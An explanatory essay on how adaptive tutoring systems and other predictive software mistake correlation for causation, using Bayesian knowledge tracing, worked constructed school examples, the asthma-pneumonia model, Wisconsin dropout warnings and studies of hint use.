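# How adaptive systems mistake correlation for causation: the case of tutoring software

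## How an adaptive tutor works and what a causal claim says

An adaptive tutor is software that chooses each student's next problem, hint or lesson from that student's record. Many teach mathematics or languages. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prowise Learn, a Dutch family of practice games that grew out of an arithmetic site called Math Garden. It has about 40,000 players a week, who submit about a million answers a day.

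Software of this kind can help students. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 50 evaluations by Kulik and Fletcher in which students with a computer tutor did better than students without one, substantially so in 39 of the 50. This is evidence about whole programs, and it doesn't show whether any particular choice within a program, such as giving a harder problem rather than an easier one, helped a student.

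An adaptive tutor makes those choices from patterns in past data, and some patterns predict a result but can't be used to change it. For example, students who finish the optional puzzles may pass the exam more often, but making everyone do the puzzles would not necessarily raise the pass rate. A system makes a learned causal error when it uses such an association as if acting on it would change the outcome by the amount observed.

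### From an answer to an estimate

In *Adaptive Learning is Hard*, Pelánek (2024) draws on more than a decade of building adaptive learning systems, including one that over 15% of Czech schools use. He divides the modelling side of a tutor into three parts. The student model estimates what a student knows from past answers. The domain model lists the skills to teach and which ones build on which. The pedagogical model, more generally called the policy, turns estimates into actions. The policy picks a problem based on the current estimate, the student answers, the student model revises the estimate, and the cycle repeats. The platform logs each round, and developers later use those logs to fit and evaluate new versions of the tutor.

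Estimating knowledge answer by answer goes by the name of knowledge tracing. The classic method comes from Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, and people now call it Bayesian knowledge tracing. Neural networks often predict the next answer better, but Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, still count the older model among the most widely used, and its parameters are ones a teacher can read. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and it needs four numbers:

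- the prior, the probability that the student already knows the skill;
- the slip rate, the probability of a wrong answer from a student who knows it;
- the guess rate, the probability of a right answer from a student who does not;
- the learning rate, the probability that a student who did not know the skill picks it up between one problem and the next.

Take a student with a prior of 0.40 for adding fractions, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. She gets a problem right. She may have known the skill and not slipped, which has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or she may have guessed, which has probability 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Bayes' rule takes the share of the first in the total:

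P(knows | right answer) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The model then adds the chance that she did not know the skill but has learned it since: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.775.

Had she got it wrong, she could either have known the skill and slipped (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04) or not known it and failed to guess the answer (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48). The estimate that she knows the skill would fall to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the learning step would bring it back up to about 0.17. The model also uses the same four numbers to forecast her answers. Before the first problem, her predicted chance of a right answer was 0.48. For the next problem, it rises to 0.74 after a right answer and falls to 0.32 after a wrong one.

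The learning rate is a single number for everything that happened between two answers, though its name makes it easy to read as a causal effect. The documentation for *pyBKT* (2021), a software library for fitting the model, includes learning from feedback "and any other instructional support" in the rate. Developers find its value by searching for the parameters that best reproduce the answers in the logs. This search doesn't compare how students did after an explanation with how the same students would have done without it.

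A second family of student models puts ability and difficulty on one scale. In the Rasch model the probability p of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

In the Rasch formula, the probability of a right answer, p, is 0.50 when the student's ability equals the problem's difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1.1, p is 0.75, and at a gap of 2.2 it is 0.90. Standard Bayesian knowledge tracing treats all problems on a skill as equally hard. To track ability as students learn, many tutors combine the Rasch formula with the Elo method from chess ratings. After each answer, the new ability is the old one plus K × (result − p), where the result is 1 for right and 0 for wrong and K sets the step size. With K at 0.4 and p at 0.75, a right answer raises the ability rating by 0.1 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.3. Prowise Learn adjusts the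 problem's difficulty by the same rule in the opposite direction, so its about 160,000 problems do not need pretesting.

### From an estimate to a choice

One common policy is a mastery rule, which keeps the student on a topic until some measure of performance crosses a threshold. With Bayesian knowledge tracing, the threshold is usually 0.95. The student above is at 0.775 after one right answer and would reach 0.945 after a second in a row and 0.989 after a third, so the tutor would move her on after the third. Cruder rules count right answers in a row.

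Any mastery threshold trades wasted practice against moving students on too soon. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) mentions thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 in earlier work, and cites an estimate that over-practice can take up as much as 58% of practice in a poorly tuned system. Reading 0.95 as "95% certain that the student has mastered the skill" can be badly wrong, as Pelánek shows in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*. He simulated students whose knowledge grew in several small steps, fitted the two-state model to their answers, and found that they almost always reached the 0.95 threshold before mastering the skill. The model has no state for partial knowledge, so its single number mixes how much a student knows with how certain the estimate is.

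Another kind of policy aims for a fixed success rate by choosing problems whose predicted p is close to a target. In *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (2011), Math Garden's target was a mean of 0.75. *Computer Adaptive Practice for a Foundation Mathematics Course* uses the same target in the CAP Quiz, an add-on for the Moodle course platform. Players on Prowise Learn can now choose between 90%, 75% and 60%. For a student with an ability of 0.5, the 75% setting selects problems with a difficulty near −0.6, and the 60% setting selects problems with a difficulty near 0.1.

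An adaptive test would aim for 50% rather than 75%, because each answer then gives the most information about ability. Vermeiren and colleagues explain that designers of practice software consider 50% too low to keep learners motivated. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how the tutor's choice of problems affects the student, and the Rasch formula doesn't cover such effects. The formula can be used to pick problems a student will get right 75% of the time, but not to determine whether practising at that rate teaches more than practising at 60%.

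### Seeing and doing

Suppose a tutor can assign a review lesson on fractions before Friday's quiz. Two probabilities are easy to confuse here.

P(pass | review seen) is the share who passed among students who, according to the logs, got the review. P(pass | do(review)) is the share who would pass if the tutor gave the review to every student, whatever their record. The "do", which is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, marks an action that someone sets from outside rather than just observes.

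The two can differ greatly. If the tutor sends the review to students with low estimates, the reviewed group starts behind and may pass less often than the rest of the school, even if the review helps every student in the group.

Statisticians also write this in terms of potential outcomes, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) does for automated decisions in courts, hospitals, schools and social services. Each person has a potential outcome for each possible action. For a student called Amina, Y(1) is her quiz result if she gets the review and Y(0) is her result if she does not. The causal effect of the review on Amina is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because she either gets the review or does not. Researchers can hope to estimate the average causal effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0)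 over all students. If 70 students in a year group of 100 would pass with the review and 60 without it, the average effect is ten percentage points. In this notation, P(pass | do(review)) is the share of students for whom Y(1) is a pass.

A confounder influences both the action and the outcome, and so makes them correlate. In this school, prior knowledge is a confounder because it determines who gets the review and affects who passes on Friday.

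When the records contain the confounder, call it X, the adjustment formula recovers the second probability from the first kind of data:

P(pass | do(review)) = sum over x of P(pass | review seen, X = x) × P(X = x)

In the school, that means computing the pass rate of reviewed students separately for those who began weak and those who began strong, then averaging the two rates by the shares of weak and strong students in the whole school. The plain pass rate of the reviewed group differs only in that it weights the same two rates by the shares of weak and strong students among the reviewed, P(X = x | review seen).

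The formula is valid only if its assumptions hold, and Liu and colleagues stress that data cannot always test them. X must include every confounder. If a teacher sends a boy to the review because he looked lost that morning, the logs don't record the reason. Students of every kind must also have some chance of getting the review and some chance of missing it, a condition statisticians call overlap. And one student's review must not change another's result, an assumption that fails if friends share their notes.

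Adaptive tutors can make one of these conditions easier to meet and another harder. When the software alone assigns review, using its own records, the logs can in principle contain everything that went into the decision, so the first condition can be met. But a strict rule such as "review for everyone below 0.50 and nobody else" eliminates overlap. No student at 0.30 ever goes without review, so the logs can't show what would have happened to one who did. When teachers and students choose, overlap tends to be better, but the reasons for the choice are harder to record.

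Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the review, the choice has no connection with prior knowledge, sleep or help from parents, so apart from luck the reviewed group has the same proportions of weak and strong students as the whole school. P(X = x | review seen) then equals P(X = x), the two sets of weights are the same, and P(pass | review seen) equals P(pass | do(review)). Random assignment also handles confounders that nobody measured or thought of, which adjustment cannot do. In a class of thirty the proportions will still be off by luck, but a larger trial shrinks that error.

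### How software without beliefs can get causes wrong

An adaptive tutor has no beliefs about causes, but it treats a correlation as causal in the sense that its rule for choosing material works only if the correlation is causal. Suppose the logs show that 80% of students pass after video A and 70% after video B, and the tutor serves whichever video has the higher pass rate. The program only compares two numbers, but serving A is the right choice, other than by luck, only if A would still have the higher pass rate when the tutor assigns the videos, that is, only if P(pass | do(A)) is higher than P(pass | do(B)). If A leads because stronger students had been choosing it for themselves, the correlation is spurious, meaning that it does not come from the video causing students to pass, and the lead will shrink or vanish once everyone gets A.

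Many uses of correlation need no such condition. A school deciding how many desks to put out for the resit needs only a good forecast of who will fail. Problems start when the school uses the forecast to decide who gets what. Liu and colleagues compare two policies for allocating a scarce resource, which in a school might be hours with a human tutor. One gives the hours to students with the worst expected result without them, a ranking by Y(0). The other gives them to students whose results the hours would improve most, a ranking by Y(1) − Y(0). The two policies can select different students. There are decent reasons to prefer the neediest, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but a school that ranks by need has no grounds to expect the largest gain in scores.

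The error can occur in a tutor's student model, its policy or its evaluation. It occurs in the student model when developers interpret a fitted parameter as a causal effect. If the fitted learning rate is 0.15 for lesson A and 0.10 for lesson B, A may teach better, or it may have had quicker students. The error occurs in the policy when the tutor ranks actions by how well students in the logs did afterward, as with the two videos.

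Evaluation is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the software may work exactly as its designers intended while they draw the wrong conclusion from its records. Zhang and colleagues' work on mastery thresholds is a good example, partly because they are open about the problem. They studied 543 students on Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp in seven African countries, and used Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate what each student knew at the end of one short lesson. Students with estimates of 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's problems right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The 14-point gap shrank to about 4 points in a statistical model that accounted for differences between students and between problems.

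They suggest that 0.98 may be a better threshold than the customary 0.95, but they also say that the correlation does not prove causation, since the students who reach 0.98 may be the kind who do well on both lessons anyway. Rori had no mastery rule at the time, so the software never kept students practising until they reached 0.98, as a higher threshold would. Testing whether that helps would mean randomly assigning students a threshold of 0.95 or 0.98 and comparing the two groups one lesson later.

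## Mistaking a correlation for an effect: a worked tutoring case

This case is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Before a unit test, teachers at a large school use a practice platform to assign each student either a hard or an easy problem set. They know from lessons which students are strong, and they mostly give those students the hard sets. The platform records which set each student got and whether the student passed, but not what the teachers know.

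| Students | Set | Number | Pass rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Hard | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Strong | Easy | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Struggling | Hard | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Struggling | Easy | 800 | 50% | 400 |

Of the 2,000 students, 1,340 pass. Suppose that within each group, nothing else that affects the test result influenced which set a student got. The 200 strong students with easy sets are then otherwise comparable to the 800 with hard ones, and the same holds among struggling students, so the differences in pass rates within each group are causal effects. A hard set raises a strong student's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90%, and lowers a struggling student's by 20, from 50% to 30%.

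The logs lack the first column of the table. In them, 720 + 60 = 780 of the 1,000 students with hard sets passed, which is 78%, and 160 + 400 = 560 of the 1,000 with easy sets passed, which is 56%. The developers then release a version that assigns the sets itself and always picks the kind with the higher pass rate, so everyone gets a hard set. If the 78% pass rate held for all 2,000 students, 1,560 would pass, 220 more than before. Instead, 900 strong students and 300 struggling ones pass, a total of 1,200, which is 140 fewer than before.

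### Where the 22 points come from

Most of the gap between 78% and 56% comes from which students the teachers chose for hard sets. If those students had worked on easy sets instead, 640 of the 800 strong students and 100 of the 200 struggling ones would have passed, or 74% of the group. The students who did get easy sets passed at 56%, so the teachers' choices account for 18 points of the gap. The other 4 points, from 74% to 78%, are a real effect of hard sets on a group that was four-fifths strong. But in the group that got easy sets, which was four-fifths struggling, switching to hard ones would lower the pass rate from 56% to 42%.

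Across the whole school, the effect is the average of a 4-point gain and a 14-point loss, which is a loss of 5 points. The adjustment formula gives the same answer. Half the students are strong and half are struggling, so:

P(pass | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

P(pass | do(easy)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65

The size of the learned causal error is the difference in the logs minus the difference that the action makes:

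(0.78 − 0.56) − (0.60 − 0.65) = 0.27

That is 27 percentage points, enough to make a harmful change look like a very good one.

Correcting the average would still leave the school worse off than it was under the teachers:

| Policy | Strong students who pass | Struggling students who pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers choose | 880 | 460 | 1,340 |
| Hard sets for all | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
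| Easy sets for all | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Hard for strong, easy for struggling | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |

Easy sets are better on average, but giving them to everyone would produce 40 fewer passes than the teachers' assignments did, because the teachers had already matched four in five students to the right set. Matching every student to the right set would produce 1,400 passes. To do that, the platform would need an estimate of each set's effect on each kind of student and a way to identify which kind each student is. It could estimate the effects by reweighting the logs if they recorded which students are strong.

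### An accurate forecast and a wrong decision

As a forecast, 78% is right. If the teachers go on assigning the sets, about 78% of next year's students with hard sets will pass too. The figure goes wrong only when the platform uses it to decide who gets which set, because that changes who the hard-set students are. (When the platform later retrains, its newest logs will contain no easy sets to compare with.)

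In a second constructed school, teachers toss a coin to decide which students get hard sets, and the logs also show 78% and 56%. Here the hard sets cause the 22-point difference, so giving them to everyone yields 1,560 passes. The two schools have the same logs and forecasts, but giving everyone hard sets would succeed in the second and fail in the first. The schools differ in how teachers chose who got hard sets, and a better forecast from the same records can't reveal that.

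*2-Step Agent* (2026), a study of how a decision maker learns from AI forecasts, gives a mathematical example in which an accurate forecast makes a decision worse. Apart from noise, a person's outcome is a baseline plus the treatment's effect times the dose, which is measured from a reference level and can be negative. For someone with a baseline of 1, the model correctly forecasts an outcome of 2, so past treatment must account for the extra 1. This could mean that past doses averaged +1 and the treatment adds 1 per unit, or that they averaged −1 and it subtracts 1 per unit. The decision maker at first correctly expects the treatment to help, but wrongly assumes an average past dose of −1. After seeing the forecast, it concludes that the treatment does harm and switches to the worse action.

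### Similar faults

Developers of predictive software check most routinely for overfitting, in which a model picks up chance features of its training sample. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a regression that estimates one coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. Shrinking the second towards zero would probably improve the predictions, and developers choose how much to shrink it by holding back part of the data and testing which version predicts that part best. The same check would not catch the platform's error, because teachers also assigned the sets of the held-back students. More data would not help either. With two million students, the gap in the logs would still be 22 points, with a smaller margin of error.

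Shortcut learning is closer to the platform's error. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. A program that marks photographed homework might learn that work on squared paper is usually right, because the school that supplied the photographs gave squared paper to its top classes. Photographs from other schools would expose the fault. The platform would still forecast well at other schools if they had a similar mix of students and their teachers assigned sets in the same way. It goes wrong when it starts choosing the sets itself. This could also be described as a failure on new data, but the data are new because of the platform's own decision. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), on models that forecast the course of a disease, makes much the same distinction, listing the reading of forecasts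 as treatment effects separately from the failures that occur when a model moves to a hospital with different practices.

Choosing a bad goal is a different error from mistaking a correlation for an effect. Liu and colleagues describe health programmes that are meant for the patients in greatest need but enrol patients by predicted medical cost, because billing records are easy to get. A randomised trial can show which problem set produces more passes, but not whether the unit test measures anything worth learning. In the constructed case a pass is, by assumption, exactly what the school wants, so the choice of goal did not cause the loss of 140.

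Unfairness concerns who gains and who loses. Hard sets for all would let 20 more strong students pass and 160 fewer struggling ones, which many people would call unfair as well as wasteful. Even a school that estimates the causal effects correctly still has to decide what is fair. If it matches sets to students, the pass rates are 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points. If it gives everyone easy sets, the gap narrows to 30 points, but only because 100 more strong students fail. The struggling students do equally well either way. I think most teachers would choose matching.

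### When a forecast is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a good forecast, and that insisting on causal evidence for all of them wastes effort. In their example, one policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and another who sees clouds must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is.

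They express the difference in one equation. Let π be the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the action's direct payoff, which can depend on the outcome, as an umbrella's value depends on the rain. Calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The bracketed term is the payoff from changing the outcome, and calculating it requires a causal effect, ∂Y/∂X₀. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so the bracketed term is zero and only the forecast matters. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on the bracketed term. A problem set is like the rain dance, because a school assigns it so that students will learn from it, but the platform in the constructed case relies only on a forecast, as if the problem set were an umbrella.

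Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is joint replacement. They studied 98,090 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. About 4.2% died between one and twelve months after the operation. Recovery is slow and painful, so these patients went through surgery and had little time to enjoy the benefit. The researchers fitted a model to two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth it ranked as riskiest, 24% died in that period. They estimated by simulation that giving those operations to eligible patients at medium risk instead would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year across Medicare. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have lived.

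The forecast is enough here because doctors already know the causal effect: a new joint helps people who live long enough to use it. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. They also checked whether the riskiest patients stood to gain more from surgery, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. If the riskiest patients had been in the worst pain, ranking by risk would have been much harder to defend.

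*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point. Prediction is enough when the decision maker already knows how the decision changes the outcome; otherwise, someone has to estimate the effect. In earlier work, Liu and colleagues cite a formal result that prediction alone is adequate for choosing whom to help if and only if there is what they call a sufficient action, one that improves the outcome for every person whatever their circumstances. They describe a Los Angeles programme that may come close to meeting this condition. It uses forecasts of homelessness to offer people cash before they lose their homes. If the cash is effective enough for nearly everyone, the programme mainly needs to identify who is likely to become homeless.

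The same forecast can pass this test for one action and fail it for another. US courts use risk scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Jail severely restricts a defendant's liberty, but it prevents both while it lasts, so a judge has a fairly good idea of how detention would affect those outcomes. Some courts use the same scores to decide who gets supervised release, which ranges from electronic tagging to meetings with a counsellor. As Liu and colleagues point out, the evidence on whether supervision works is mixed, and a score for the risk of missing court doesn't identify which defendants would turn up if supervised. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues use bail data to argue that algorithms could improve judges' decisions, but they too say this depends on unbiased estimates of what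 would have happened under other decisions.

The people at highest risk are sometimes the ones who gain most from help, and then ranking by risk gives nearly the right order. But Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that scored people on unemployment benefit by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to attend job services. Black and colleagues (2003) found that the predicted duration was in general unrelated to how much the services helped, so better forecasts of duration would not have improved the programme's results much.

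Adaptive tutors mostly face rain-dance problems, where the right decision depends on what an action causes. A hint or an easier problem is supposed to change what a student learns, and developers seldom know in advance by how much. One exception is a tutor that skips practice on a skill because it predicts the student would get every problem right. It can rely largely on that forecast, provided that more practice on a known skill adds little.

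### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real example, a medical project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

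A less accurate method in the same project produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

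In the earlier notation, the model estimated P(death | asthma) among patients receiving their usual care, but the hospitals needed P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). The pneumonia data recorded what kind of patient each one was but not the care that followed, whereas the tutoring logs recorded the action but not what kind of student received it.

The researchers decided against trying the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature, but they couldn't read the networks, so they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues mention pregnancy as a possible one. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight in that model and change it. The case is evidence that accurate models learn such patterns, but it doesn't measure the damage they do, because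 no patient was harmed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found the asthma pattern again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, and they suspect this is also because such patients get earlier and more aggressive care. Its estimated risk also drops above age 100, which they attribute to mild overfitting because so few patients were that old. More centenarians in the data would probably remove that drop, but more asthma patients treated in the same way would only make the asthma pattern more certain.

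Repairing the model takes knowledge from outside the data. A doctor can set the asthma weight to zero, but that only makes asthma neutral, and Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. To make the weight positive, someone has to judge how much higher that risk is. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. In his talk slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. For treatment decisions, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that developers should judge a model mainly by how it changes treatment and patient outcomes, and less by how well it predicts.

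### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

The same question arises on a large scale in schools. Since 2012, the US state of Wisconsin has given its schools a forecast of how likely each student in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. The Dropout Early Warning System uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to label each student as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that schools attend to high-risk students first, but lets the schools decide what help to give.

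Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the forecasts for about 215,000 students whose later graduation they could check. The labels sorted students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. The gap of more than 13 points between moderate-risk and high-risk students doesn't show that the high-risk label lowers a student's chance of graduating, because the label goes to students who were already less likely to graduate. The labels' accuracy doesn't show that they help students either.

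Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a label with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. For nearly all students, the cutoff between high and moderate risk was a predicted graduation chance of about 0.755. Students at 0.754 and 0.756 have almost the same prospects, but the school sees the first labeled high risk and the second moderate risk. The researchers took students within 0.01 of the cutoff, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the gap is the causal effect of the label.

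The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), based on 1,888 students. The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low one (interval −2.7 to 7.1). These results are compatible with no effect or with a large one. A gain of 5 points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The forecasts had been accurate for nearly a decade, but the study did not establish whether the labels had helped. It also provides little evidence about students far from the borders between labels, such as those at greatest risk.

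Perdomo and colleagues also question whether individual forecasts are needed. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students ranked as riskiest by each model, 61% graduated on time under the full model's ranking and 68% under the school-level model's. Suppose some form of help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any student who is not already almost certain to graduate. In a year group of about 65,000, giving it to either 11% would produce about 360 more graduates, so the more accurate model would have no advantage. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach is also "much more actionable", since a state can direct money or training to whole schools. The conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which is itself a causal assumption. The researchers found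 no clear differences in effect between the kinds of students they compared, but their intervals were so wide that they could easily have missed some. The school-level model also tends to miss struggling students in successful districts.

The forecasts also had a fairness problem. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6, so a school starting with the lowest scores would reach the White students first. Learning the true effect of the labels would not correct this difference.

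Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help, which could explain the uncertain result. Other trials fit that explanation without proving it. The US Department of Education ran a randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools and found, after a year, slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report that, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advising together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing whom to advise.

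## Help and usage: why the students who get more support differ

In most of the cases so far, teachers, doctors or officials decided who got what. On many learning platforms, students make some of these choices themselves by pressing a button for a hint, an explanation or a chat with a human tutor. They mostly ask for help when they are stuck, and they often get the next problem wrong too. Help is therefore correlated with failure in the logs, and would be even if every hint helped.

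Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where an indication is a reason for giving a treatment. The review lesson in the first section had the same problem when the tutor sent it to students with low estimates.

### A confounder that changes within a lesson

In another constructed case, twenty students have the same pretest score, and the tutor offers each a hint at 50 points in the course. Each student is confused at half of these points. She asks for the hint four times in five when she is confused and one time in five when she is not.

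| State of the student | Hint | Occasions | Next problem right | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | Yes | 400 | 40% | 160 |
| Confused | No | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Not confused | Yes | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Not confused | No | 400 | 90% | 360 |

Suppose confusion is the only thing that affects both whether students ask for a hint and whether they get the next problem right. Suppose also that half the students are confused, and that a hint raises a confused student's chance of success by 10 percentage points but makes no difference to anyone else. The average effect of a hint is then 5 points. But the logs don't record confusion. They show that students get 250 of 500 next problems right after a hint (50%) and 390 of 500 without one (78%), so hints appear to lower the success rate by 28 points.

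Adjusting for the pretest doesn't change the 28-point difference, because all twenty students have the same pretest score. Comparing each student with herself doesn't help either, because each is confused half the time and mostly asks for help then. Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* that a request often comes from immediate confusion or a specific misconception, neither of which a slowly changing measure can detect.

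The tutor's running estimate changes after every answer, so it is a better guide than a pretest, but it still lags behind the student. She can tell she is lost as soon as she reads a problem, while the estimate doesn't change until she answers. The student in the first section had an estimate of 0.775 after one right answer, and it would stay there while she read the next problem with no idea how to begin.

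A policy that picked whichever action preceded more right answers would stop offering hints. In the constructed case, students get 640 of 1,000 next problems right when they decide for themselves whether to ask for a hint. Without hints they would get 600, and all 40 lost answers would come from times when a confused student would have asked for one. Giving a hint every time would produce 650. Adding the pretest score to the policy would change nothing. Hint requests still predict fewer right answers, so a student model can reasonably lower its estimate of a student's knowledge when the student asks for a hint.

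### Hints, explanations and human tutors

In their 2008 paper *Does help help?*, Beck, Chang, Mostow and Corbett used statistical models to control for the differences they could observe. Sales and Pane (2020) report in *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* that Beck and colleagues got conflicting results from different methods. Goldin and colleagues (2012) found that the apparent effect of a hint varied between students. On average it was negative for the first two hints on a problem and positive for the last.

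Sales and Pane studied the Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program from the US company Carnegie Learning. A student who gets stuck can ask for a series of hints about the next step, the last of which shows the complete solution. Their logs come from a trial in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned schools to the program or to their usual algebra course. The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools, according to *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018). In the second year, high school students with the program scored a fifth of a standard deviation higher on the final test than the control group, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 58th. But RAND assigned the program at random but not the use of hints, so students who asked for many hints still differed from those who asked for few.

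A count of hints would largely measure how little algebra a student knows. Sales and Pane therefore looked only at problems on which a student made an error or asked for a hint, and calculated the share of these on which the student asked for a hint. They classed students with a share above about 0.6 as high hint users. This group made up 30% of the 2,108 students in the analysis. They estimated each student's probability of being a high user from pretest scores, background, class and school, and then matched high and low users in the same school with similar probabilities. High users scored 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations lower on the final test than their matches, depending on how the researchers weighted the matched groups. High users had slightly higher pretest scores than their matches, so the pretest can't explain the gap.

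Sales and Pane calculated how far a confounder they had missed could move their results. If it mattered as much as the pretest, the true effect behind the −0.18 estimate could be anywhere from −0.41 to +0.06, and the ranges for the other two estimates would reach about +0.2. If it mattered only as much as ethnicity, their second most important variable, the range for the −0.18 estimate would be −0.30 to −0.05, still negative, but the ranges for the other two would include zero. It seems likely that they missed a confounder, because their measure of difficulty counts a careless slip the same as complete confusion, and a confused student has more reason to ask for help.

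They also compared the program group with the control schools and found that the program as a whole may have done more for the kind of student who asks for many hints. Both this result and the matched comparison could be right, although they seem to conflict. For example, frequent askers might gain more than other students from the program's immediate error messages and still lose a little by asking so often.

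Zhang, Worden and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, looked at a much shorter period. They studied the 7,179 students who got a particular proportional reasoning problem wrong on ASSISTments, a platform for US middle school mathematics. In the final comparison, 821 students had asked only for a step-by-step explanation, 3,659 only for the answer, and 1,535 for no help. The outcome was whether students got the next problem on the same skill right.

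To account for prior knowledge, they trained a neural network on 1.7 million logged answers and used it to estimate each student's mastery of 189 skills. They then gave more weight to comparison students whose estimates resembled those of the explanation group. The table shows the results from their simplest weighting method, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Students who asked for an explanation | Compared with | Difference in success on the next problem |
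|---|---|---|
| All 821 | No help | −18.5 (−25.0 to −14.7) |
| All 821 | Answer only | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.6) |
| 228 who spent longer than average | No help | −13.9 (−17.9 to −9.3) |
| 228 who spent longer than average | Answer only | +4.8 (0.2 to 9.5) |

The first two rows concern the same explanation and the same next problem, but the apparent harm disappears when the comparison group changes. Students who asked for the answer had at least decided they needed help, while many of those who asked for nothing may have made a slip and spotted it. Most of the 18.5 points probably come from this difference between students who need help and students who don't, although it's possible that explanations and bare answers are equally harmful. The neural network's estimates, which summarise a student's history, can't distinguish a slip on this problem from real confusion about it.

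Zhang and colleagues suspect other differences. Some students may ask for explanations just to get through the assignment, and some who ask for none may be more persistent or get help from a friend. These are good reasons for caution about the −18.5, even though the researchers rated it as robust to unobserved confounding in their own sensitivity analysis.

The last row compares fairly diligent students who got explanations with all students who sought answers, diligent or not, because the researchers selected for time spent only within the explanation group. Diligence alone might account for 5 points, so the row is weak evidence that explanations help students who read them carefully. The smaller harm in the third row is also uncertain, because it was −18.4 under a second weighting method, almost the same as for the whole group.

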